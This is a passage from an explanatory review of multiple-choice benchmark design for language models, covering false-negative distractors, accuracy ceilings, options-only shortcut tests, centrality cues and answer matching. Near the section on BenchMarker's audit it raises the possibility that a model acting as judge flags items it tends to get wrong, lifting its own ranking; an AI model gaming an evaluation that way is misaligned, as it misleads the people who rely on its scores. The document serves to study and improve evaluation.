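In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) checked whether documents used as wrong results in a search test were relevant to the test queries. They paired 50 documents with the query that matched each one best by BM25, and another 50 with a random query. Claude, a language model, judged eight BM25 pairs and one random pair partly relevant, and none fully relevant. All nine came from the two biomedical collections. Levy and colleagues conclude that BM25 finds texts that share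 general words such as "cancer" with the query but don't answer it.

Finding no fully relevant pair among 50 doesn't rule out a true rate of 5%, because a sample of that size would still contain none about 8% of the time. Levy and colleagues also looked for the best query for each document in a small set, whereas a benchmark designer looks for the best text for each question in a large pool. The designer's matches will usually be closer and so more likely to be right.

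For embedding search, *MRMR* (2025), a retrieval benchmark that combines text and images, reports a human check of the top results from its best encoder. In samples of 120 documents, 2.5% in the knowledge tasks and 3.3% in the theorem tasks were right answers that the benchmark had not labelled as right. Its annotators had already been told to look for documents that suit more than one query, so a pool built without that instruction would probably contain more unlabelled right answers. None of these studies compares BM25 and embedding search on the same pool, though Gupta and colleagues warn that a stronger search can return more false negatives.

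### The highest score a perfect model can expect

False negatives put a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose a share e of the items has exactly one extra right option, and a perfect model chooses between the two right options evenly. It gets all the sound items and half of the others:

accuracy = (1 − e) × 1 + e × 1/2 = 1 − e/2

Suppose someone builds a six-option test from the 100 conversations, with the right reply and five BM25 replies in each item. The ten acceptable replies affect at most ten items, so e is at most 0.10 and the ceiling is at least 95%. If all ten were in the same two conversations, the perfect model would pick the key one time in six there and score 98.3% overall. The ceiling is at least 97.5% with random replies and at least 99% with human-written ones. So a model that made no mistakes could still score about four points lower with BM25 replies than with human-written ones.

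At higher rates, more items have several extra right options. If 8% of the BM25 replies were acceptable and they were spread at random, the ceiling for six options would be about 82%. If one distractor in ten were right, close to the rate *QASC*'s annotators found, the ceiling for four options would be 86%.

VCR's human score gives a rough upper bound on the share of its questions that have a second right answer. A majority vote of five workers matched the answer key on 91% of 200 questions. If every mismatch came from a second right answer, and the vote went to that answer half the time, 18% of the questions would have one. Some of the mismatches were surely ordinary mistakes, so the real share is probably lower.

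This ceiling assumes that a model chooses evenly between the two right options. The original reply often fits a conversation better than a borrowed one, so a good model will prefer it and the ceiling rises. If the borrowed option is better than the marked one, the model will choose it every time and the ceiling falls to 1 − e. When the two options are equally good, a score well above the ceiling is suspicious. A model that picks the marked option in 40 out of 40 such items must be recognising it some other way, such as through a shortcut cue or memorised answers.

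### Similarity limits, relabelling and human review

The simplest remedy is to discard candidates that are too similar to the key, as CaseHOLD does above 0.75 and *LAR-ECHR* above 0.8. The barber example shows that such a limit can keep a paraphrase of the key and discard a good distractor. It also can't catch a right answer that differs from the key. In one of the conversations, an interviewer tells an applicant that the company has turned him down. The collection lists five right replies. In one he is shocked because he had felt confident, and in another he thanks the interviewer and promises to keep trying. These two replies have little in common, so if one were the key, the limit would allow the other as a distractor.

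Relabelling avoids this by comparing each candidate with the question. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a method for cleaning the data used to train search encoders. The method takes a query, a passage known to be right and several mined passages, and works as follows.

1. A language model copies out the part of each passage that helps to answer the query, or reports that there is none.
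2. The model ranks these extracts by how directly and correctly they answer the query.
3. A mined passage that ranks above the known right one becomes a right answer too.
4. A mined passage that ranks lower but contains a relevant extract is removed, because its status is doubtful.
5. A passage with no relevant extract stays as a wrong answer.

On a standard set of search tests, encoders trained after both relabelling and removal did better than those trained after only one of the two. Combining them works well for training data, where losing a few useful negatives does little harm.

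ARHN's fourth step is too strict for test items. Suppose the question is when the Mill Street office closed, the key is October, and a candidate gives the date as March. That candidate would make a good distractor, but ARHN would remove it because it contains an attempt at an answer. The passages that are sure to stay are those that don't answer the question at all, and a test-taker can often reject these immediately. By contrast, in their benchmark about a fictional company, Wang and colleagues (a different team from VCR's critics) kept a document only if it was on topic and contained a factual error. A designer could combine the two methods by having the model extract each candidate's answer, then keeping the candidates whose answers are definitely wrong.

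Any model used for relabelling may share mistakes with the models under test. ARHN prompts the language model to work out the likely answer from its own knowledge before ranking the extracts. If it gets a hard question wrong, it may treat a valid distractor as a right answer, and the designer will lose an item that would have exposed the same mistake in similar models. Using a relabelling model from a different developer reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

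People are still the best check, but the two dialogue studies show that they need clear instructions about what counts as right. A set of 400 four-option items has 1,200 distractors, so having three annotators review each one takes 3,600 judgements. Reviewing only the distractors that strong models chose requires fewer judgements. For a fair comparison, the reviewers should check the errors of all the models, and the designer should remove faulty items from every model's score. If they checked only one model's errors, the other models could still be marked wrong for choosing a second right answer.

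### Distractors written by a language model

If mined texts are sometimes right by accident, a designer might prefer wrong ones written by a language model. *Don't Retrieve, Generate* (Sinha, 2025) tested this for training search models. Each of four language models, ranging from 4 to 30 billion parameters, received queries with the right passages and wrote five passages per query meant to look relevant without answering it. Sinha compared these with passages mined by BM25 and by a cross-encoder.

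The written passages mostly had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the right ones, and Sinha describes them as "potentially bordering on false negatives". The mined passages covered a much wider range of similarity. Across ten search tests, on a rank-based measure with a maximum of 1, encoders averaged 0.359 when trained on passages mined with BM25 and 0.366 when trained on those mined with the cross-encoder. An encoder trained on the written passages from all four models averaged 0.292. Larger models didn't reliably produce better training passages, since the model with 14 billion parameters beat the one with 30 billion.

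A high cosine doesn't show that the written passages were right. A passage with one altered date would also be very close to the original, yet it would make a good distractor. Sinha reports no human check of how many passages answered the query. The training scores may be lower simply because an encoder learns less from negatives that are all alike.

The human check by Lee and colleagues is more direct evidence. Their annotators accepted 4.2% of GPT-3's supposedly wrong replies, three times the rate for those that people wrote. Each prompt included two worked examples, and Lee and colleagues say GPT-3 produced acceptable replies more often without them. In one of its "wrong" replies, the rejected applicant says that he is stunned and thanks the interviewer for at least giving a reason.

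GPT-3's replies were still useful for training. A BERT model trained on them ranked the right reply first in 93.7% of conversations when the alternatives were wrong replies written by people, compared with 85.7% for training on BM25 replies. This comparison favours GPT-3, because its worked examples came from the same collection of human-written replies as the test. Still, it shows that a model can learn a good deal from a source with more false negatives than human writers produce.

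Mask-and-fill had a lower rate than GPT-3 in the same check, probably because it deliberately inserts an error instead of relying on a model to produce a wrong reply. But its replies are often ungrammatical. When a hotel asks a guest about his stay, one Mask-and-fill reply is "I enjoyed at lot at the marriage". Nobody would mark that as right, but a test-taker can also reject it without seeing the question.

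## TruthfulQA and an audit of twelve benchmarks: finding the answer without the question

TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark from 2021, also had many wrong options that a test-taker could reject without seeing the question. Its 817 questions test whether a language model repeats common misconceptions. The designers wrote the questions mainly for free answers, which people or a program graded against lists of true and false reference answers. The lists included many paraphrases so that graders would recognise an answer in different words. The multiple-choice version took its options from these lists, typically one true answer and four or five false ones.

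In that version, the paraphrases became a shortcut to the answer. One item asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and the options are smoking weed, smoking marijuana, drug use and the loss of innocence in children. Only one option can be right, so smoking weed and smoking marijuana, which mean the same thing, must both be wrong. The correct answer is the loss of innocence in children, which is also the only option that isn't about drugs.

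Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, built a simple decision rule from these two observations in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025). The rule is to cross out every option that implies another, separately look for the odd one out, and guess from whichever step leaves fewer options. Applied perfectly, it would get 79.6% of the items right without the question, compared with 22% for blind guessing. The best model at the time scored 80.8% with the question.

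The 79.6% figure depends on a person's judgement of which option is odd in each of 256 items, and someone who knows the true answer may find the false ones easier to group together. When the model Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rule, also without the question, it got about two thirds of the items right, which is still 0.57 after correction for guessing.

### The two-option version

Evans, Chua and Lin (January 2025) responded in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* with a version that has only two options, the true answer and one false one, so there is no odd one out. They picked the false answer by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the true answer in format and length. They recommended the new version for all future tests but thought that earlier scores were probably valid, because nearly every model they tried did better with two options than with the old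 set. They argued that capable models should have done better on the old version if the extra options had been helping them.

Guessing weakens this argument because it succeeds more often with two options. A model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses the rest scores 80% with two options and about 69% on the old version, so the odd-one-out cue could add up to 11 points to its old score without raising it above the new one. A better reason to trust the earliest scores is that the original procedure computed the probability of each answer separately, so the options never appeared together in the prompt. The cue became a bigger problem when researchers began listing all the options in the prompt.

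The new version also has cues to the true answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on half of the new pairs with the questions removed. On the other half, it picked the true answer 83% of the time.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found part of the explanation with a much simpler classifier, which uses only six features of an answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length and how varied its words are. The classifier correctly labeled 68.9% of the answers as true or false. Negation mattered most. According to the project's website, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A solver that picks the answer opening with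 a negation, and guesses at random if both or neither do, would therefore be right 0.5 + (0.25 − 0.06)/2 = 59.5% of the time.

Negation here partly reflects the subject matter, because the truth about a misconception is often "no". But a model that has learned only that the answer to such questions is usually "no" would get credit for knowledge it lacks. Namjoo and colleagues repaired the set by repeatedly deleting the pair that most helped their classifier and retraining it. They then restored any pairs that did no harm. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the classifier scored 52.2%. The repair covers only those six features, so other cues may remain.

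### When a model infers the question

An options-only test, like the ones above, gives a model the answer options without the question. A score above chance means that the options contain information about which one is correct, but it doesn't mean that the benchmark is flawed.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a soda can listed with styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut. It might instead infer that the question is about recycling, since the other three are hard to recycle, and answer that question. In that case it would be using the knowledge that the item was meant to test.

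To distinguish the two, Balepur and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the question. Another model compared the guess with the real question. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models choose the correct answer but guess the question wrong. On TruthfulQA, this criterion lowered the apparent share of items with shortcuts from 83% to 6%.

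The 6% is probably too low, because many TruthfulQA options repeat the question. In one item about gazing at your reflection in a lake, the correct option restates nearly the whole question and adds only that nothing happens. A model can easily reconstruct the question from such options and still choose its answer by looking for the odd one out. A model that guesses the question correctly therefore may not have inferred it before answering.

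A third possibility is that the model remembers the question from training. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) used almost the same test on medical exam questions but drew the opposite conclusion, treating a successful reconstruction as a sign that the model had seen the question in training. The strongest of their 14 models reconstructed about one question in four from the options. Their accuracy held up on the rest, so memorised questions don't seem to account for most of their scores. But a model may remember an answer without being able to reproduce the question, and neither study can fully separate inference from recall.

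An options-only test is easier to interpret when the options come from a shared pool. In CaseHOLD, every distractor is a holding that some judge cited for a different passage. Each of the five options is therefore the right answer to a real question, and without the passage there is no legal reason to prefer one over another. A model that clearly beat the 20% expected by chance from the options alone would have to be using clues from how the item was constructed, or remembering the item.

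### Filtering out the items that a model can guess

A designer might delete the items that a model answers correctly without seeing the question. Ovcharov (2026) tried this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, using 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options of each item, in eight random orders. It chose the right answer 38.3% of the time. It was right in all eight orders on 1,419 items, while random guessing would produce fewer than one such item on average. Ovcharov removed every item that the model got right in at least five of the eight orders.

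On the 8,128 remaining items, Haiku scored 20.4% without the question, slightly below chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. The filter had removed only the items whose answers Haiku could recognise. Many options in this exam are complete statements of law, and a model that knows the law better can pick out the one that sounds real. In one item, the statutory phrase is "perform minor everyday transactions", and another option has "various" instead of "minor".

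When a model rewrote the distractors, the blind score fell too far, to 16.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Ovcharov considers this just as exploitable, but a solver that avoided the model's pick and guessed among the other three options would score only 27.7%. The blind score on LEXam, a set of law exam questions, was at chance because its options only refer to statements in the stem, as in "i and iii".

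Ovcharov's study also checks whether a model favors one answer letter, as any options-only test should. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but it answered A on 92% of the items, and A was correct more often than any other letter. Its small margin over chance can therefore be explained by its preference for A rather than by clues in the options. Testing each item four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time, removes this effect. A model that always answers A then scores exactly 25%, and any higher score must come from the content of the options.

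### The most central option

Using the correct answer as the search query for wrong options creates a cue that hand-written options may not have. The search picks texts that resemble the correct answer and usually ignores how much they resemble one another, so the correct answer tends to be the option most similar to the rest.

Suppose each of four distractors has a similarity of 0.7 to the key and 0.5 to each of the other distractors. The key's average similarity to the other options is 0.70, and each distractor's is (0.7 + 3 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.55. A solver that picks the option with the highest average finds the key without reading the stem.

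In general, with m distractors that have a similarity of s to the key and t to one another, the key's lead is

lead = s − (s + (m − 1) × t) / m = (m − 1) × (s − t) / m

The key is the most central option whenever s is greater than t. If the distractors differ from the key in unrelated ways, t is about s², because their embeddings share only the component that points along the key. For s = 0.7, t is then about 0.49, close to the 0.5 in the example. With four distractors, the key's lead is 0.19 at s = 0.5, 0.16 at s = 0.7 and 0.04 at s = 0.95. The key is hardest to pick out when the distractors are nearly identical to it, but those distractors are also the most likely to be correct answers.

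The Mill Street item has the cue too. Its three best BM25 distractors are the sentences about the river bank, the new manager and the price of bread. The key shares 6 content words with the other three options, the river bank sentence shares 5, the manager sentence 4 and the bread sentence 1.

This is a derivation, and no one seems to have published such a solver's score on a benchmark with mined distractors. The lead in real items may be smaller, because legal distractors share stock phrases that raise t. *LAR-ECHR*'s rule against overly similar distractors lowers t and may strengthen the cue. In VCR, whose matching penalised closeness to the key, the key is the *least* central option on average.

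Educators have long known about a similar cue. Writers of exam questions often produce distractors by changing one part of the right answer at a time, so the right answer shares the most parts with the other options. *BenchMarker* includes a rule against such "convergence cues" among its 19 writing rules, and found the problem to be widespread only in TruthfulQA. The same audit covered *QASC*, whose distractors came from an automatic search. That the problem was not widespread in *QASC* is weak evidence about the cue in general, because *QASC* ranked candidates by how well they seemed to answer the question, not by closeness to the right answer.

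When distractors are found by searching with the stem, the key no longer has a reason to be more similar to the other options than they are to each other. But as SCALR shows, the key may then be the option least like the stem. Another remedy is to use some distractors as queries to find the others. The table compares three ways of choosing four distractors, assuming that each search returns a text with a similarity of 0.7 to its query and that the texts are otherwise unrelated.

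| How the four distractors are found | Key's average similarity | Highest average of a distractor |
|---|---|---|
| All four from the key | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Two from the key, then one from each of those two | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| One from the key, then three from that distractor | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The second design reduces the key's lead without removing it. The third makes a distractor the most central option in every item, so a solver could learn to avoid that option. The designer can prevent both problems by using the first design for one item in five, chosen at random, and the third for the rest. The key is then the most central option in a fifth of the items, the chance level for five options. However, most items then have three distractors that are less similar to the key, at about 0.49, and so probably easier to reject.

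The paper for any such benchmark, whatever its design, should report the scores of two solvers, one that picks the most central option and one that picks the least central. Each solver should measure centrality once by word overlap and once with an encoder that wasn't used to find the wrong options. This takes little compute and needs no language model. On CaseHOLD's 5,314 test items, a score above about 21% would be better than chance would explain.

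### Options that are common in Wikipedia

Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) tried a similar measure on exam questions in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*. Their program joins all the options of an item into one query, without the stem, and uses embedding search to fetch the five nearest passages from Wikipedia. It then assigns each passage to the option that passage most resembles. The option with the most passages counts as the most prevalent.

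Picking that option beat chance on all four sets of human-written questions, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. The largest gain was on SciQ, the school science questions, where the rule scored 34.0% with four options. The smallest, on 319 biology questions, is well within the margin of error. When models wrote the distractors, the gain depended on the model. It was as high as 14 points with Qwen models, but mostly vanished or became negative with Gemma or GPT-OSS.

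The measure may partly reflect centrality. Passages that match the joined options are likely to resemble the average of those options, so the option nearest that average should match more of them even if it is not especially common. But centrality can't be the whole explanation, because the rule's advantage largely disappeared when the passages came from a broader collection of news, forum posts and other texts. Zotos and colleagues also asked 106 people which options the public would be most likely to recognise. The more prevalent options were not more recognisable, and in some sets they tended to be less so.

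Searching for wrong options among other items' correct answers should weaken this cue, since right and wrong options then come from the same source. But the search may still return some texts far more often than others. VCR's rule of using each answer equally often would prevent this imbalance.

### BenchMarker's audit

*BenchMarker* checks each item for contamination, shortcuts and writing errors. It looks for contamination by searching the web for the stem and the key, and a model judges whether a page contains the item in nearly the same form. It tests for shortcuts with the options-only test that includes the guessed question. Models check for writing errors using the 19 rules, which come from nursing education and cover problems such as unclear stems, implausible distractors and more than one right answer.

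Balepur and colleagues compared the model judges with 8,042 human judgements. The best judge for shortcuts matched the human judgements 82% of the time. The best judge for contamination matched them only 71% of the time, mainly because the search missed pages that people found, so the true contamination rates are probably higher than the reported ones. For writing errors in benchmark items, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 82% of human judgements, compared with 74% for a judge that never reports an error. On student exam questions it matched 86%, which is lower than the 93% that never reporting an error would have scored. The audit's figures for writing errors are therefore rough, especially for well-made items.

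The audit covered up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. About 47% of TruthfulQA items were online, 23% of SocialIQA items (questions about social situations) had shortcuts, and every HellaSwag item broke at least two writing rules. Items from student exams had fewer writing errors than those written by crowd workers or programs, but were more often online, frequently on study sites.

Ten models averaged 75% on items with two or more writing errors and 83% on the rest. In MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, models scored ten points higher on contaminated items, meaning those found online, but they had no such advantage in several other sets. Items with shortcuts were no easier overall. Each comparison is between different items, so some of the gaps may reflect differences in difficulty.

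Removing contaminated items or items with shortcuts left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. Removing items with two or more writing errors moved some models by up to two places, more than random removal did. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first. However, Gemini models had judged items against 12 of the 19 rules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled seven of those. A model may well flag items it tends to get wrong, and deleting those would raise its score. Repeating the comparison with judges from companies outside the ranking would test whether this happened.

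### Repairs that added flaws

*BenchMarker* also audited revised versions of two benchmarks. GoldenSwag keeps the better items of HellaSwag, and MMLU-Pro expands MMLU's four options to as many as ten with distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo. The last column gives the accuracy, with the chance level in brackets, of the model that Chandak and colleagues trained on options without stems.

| Benchmark | Found online | With shortcuts | Writing rules broken per item | Average accuracy of ten models | Trained on options alone |
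|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0% | 31% | 42% | 78% | 87% (25%) |
| GoldenSwag | 0% | 34% | 44% | 84% | 93% (25%) |
| MMLU | 45% | 12% | 12% | 79% | 39% (25%) |
| MMLU-Pro | 24% | 12% | 15% | 63% | 41% (10%) |

MMLU-Pro became harder, as intended, but partly for the wrong reasons. The share of items with more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%, and the share with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%. For example, a question about how much an element's atomic number changes has "zero" as the key and "does not change" as a distractor. If 22% of the items have one extra right option, a perfect model that picks each of the two right options half the time would score only 89%.

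After correction for guessing, the model trained on options alone scored 0.19 on MMLU and 0.34 on MMLU-Pro, although *BenchMarker* found no increase in shortcuts. The two tests measure different things. Training on thousands of items can reveal regularities in how GPT-4 Turbo writes wrong answers that a model seeing one item at a time would not detect. Without that training, the same Qwen model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro's options, so the trained model's uncorrected 41% shows what a model could learn, not how much today's scores are inflated.

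GoldenSwag had a similar mixed result. The share of items with more than one right answer fell from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between stem and options rose from 68% to 79%. Asking a model to fix the errors doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-5.2 reduced the share of TruthfulQA items with two or more writing errors from 97% to 64%, but introduced a new error in 56% of the items.

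### How the label leaks

Differences in style or length are the easiest form of label leakage to measure. HaluEval's question-answering set, which tests whether a model can spot invented answers, is an extreme case, with invented answers averaging 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3. Given one of each, Namjoo and colleagues' six-feature classifier would rank them correctly about 97% of the time. Mining wrong options from the correct answers to other questions avoids most such differences, and rewriting all the options, as *TutorCaseBench* does, can help with the rest.

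Public source text also leaks the label, even when the item itself isn't online. In CaseHOLD, *LAR-ECHR* and PerCoR, the stem and the key come from one public document and the distractors from others. A model that has memorised the document can continue the passage and pick the option that matches. *BenchMarker*'s web search would miss this leak because it looks for the finished item. Tests that change the source, such as Arvin's renaming of the cases in CaseHOLD, are better suited to finding it.

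Ovcharov tested a related possibility, that the correct options in the judges' exam are copied from statutes and the wrong ones are invented. In 19.6% of the items, exactly one of the four options appeared word for word in a search of 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws, and that option was correct 65.1% of the time. Ovcharov reports that the search was 12.8% accurate and calls this below chance, but the figure counts items where the search selected no option as wrong. With random guesses on those items, it would score about 33%, not far below Haiku's 38.3%. Copied text may therefore matter more than Ovcharov concludes, although results from Haiku and a second model conflicted on whether items with copied correct answers were easier.

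The label can also leak when nearly identical items or options appear in both the training and test data. Of the 14,900 items in HaluBench, another test for invented answers, 10,000 are copied word for word from HaluEval, with their labels. Training a model on HaluEval and testing it on HaluBench therefore largely tests its memory. Mined benchmarks are at risk because their pools contain near-duplicates. If fifty judges summarise the same holding in nearly the same words, a random split puts some of the summaries in the training data and others in the test data. Splitting by source is safer because it keeps all citations of a case on the same side.

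Such overlap could even affect options-only tests. Chandak and colleagues split TruthfulQA at random, so if two questions about the same misconception fell in different halves, their model may have learned the truth from one and used it to answer the other. Some of its 83% score could then come from leaked knowledge rather than cues in the wording.

### Free answers or better options

Chandak and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should drop the options. In their method, answer matching, a model answers the question in its own words without seeing any options, and a second model decides whether the answer means the same as the key. They compared several ways of grading one model on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and measured each method's agreement with the program on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Answer matching by a model with only 1.7 billion parameters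 scored 0.97, and ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26. On MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, recent models used as matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

The change also moved several models up or down the rankings and lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20 points. It did not raise the cost, because models write longer responses when they are given options.

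In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, average accuracy on medical questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the options were removed. Part of such a drop comes from questions that need their options. A question that begins "which of the following" has no definite answer without the list, yet the judge accepts only the original key. Chandak and colleagues removed such questions before comparing the formats, which cut their data by more than half.

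Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, accept much of the criticism but want to keep multiple choice for some purposes. They think free-form answers should have a larger role because people mostly use language models to produce text. But models also have to choose between given answers, for example when they rank search results or grade other models. For these uses, they recommend repairs from education, such as rules for writing questions, penalties for wrong guesses, and statistical methods that identify uninformative questions. They also suggest having a model justify its choice, which could expose a right answer reached for a bad reason.

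Options can also supply information that a right-or-wrong score discards. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, modelled how 189 language models distributed their preferences over all the options of 31,554 items. Their method predicted the models' responses to other items better than methods that record only whether an answer was right. The main purpose of a benchmark with both lexical and dense distractors is to show which wrong option a model prefers.

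Free-form answers suit the mined benchmarks poorly. A judge could continue a legal argument in many acceptable ways, so grading each continuation against the one in the judgment would mark good answers wrong. The low agreement of 0.26 also matters less for these benchmarks, because it measures how well multiple choice predicts whether a model can produce an answer, while CaseHOLD and *LAR-ECHR* test whether it can recognise one.

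A compromise is to show the stem with one option at a time and ask whether that option is right. The model must accept the correct option and reject every distractor. On the mathematics problems this raised the agreement from 0.26 to 0.43, still far below answer matching. The method is particularly useful for mined distractors, because a model given one option at a time cannot compare them to find the most central one or the odd one out. Cues within a single option, such as its length or a name repeated from the stem, would remain.
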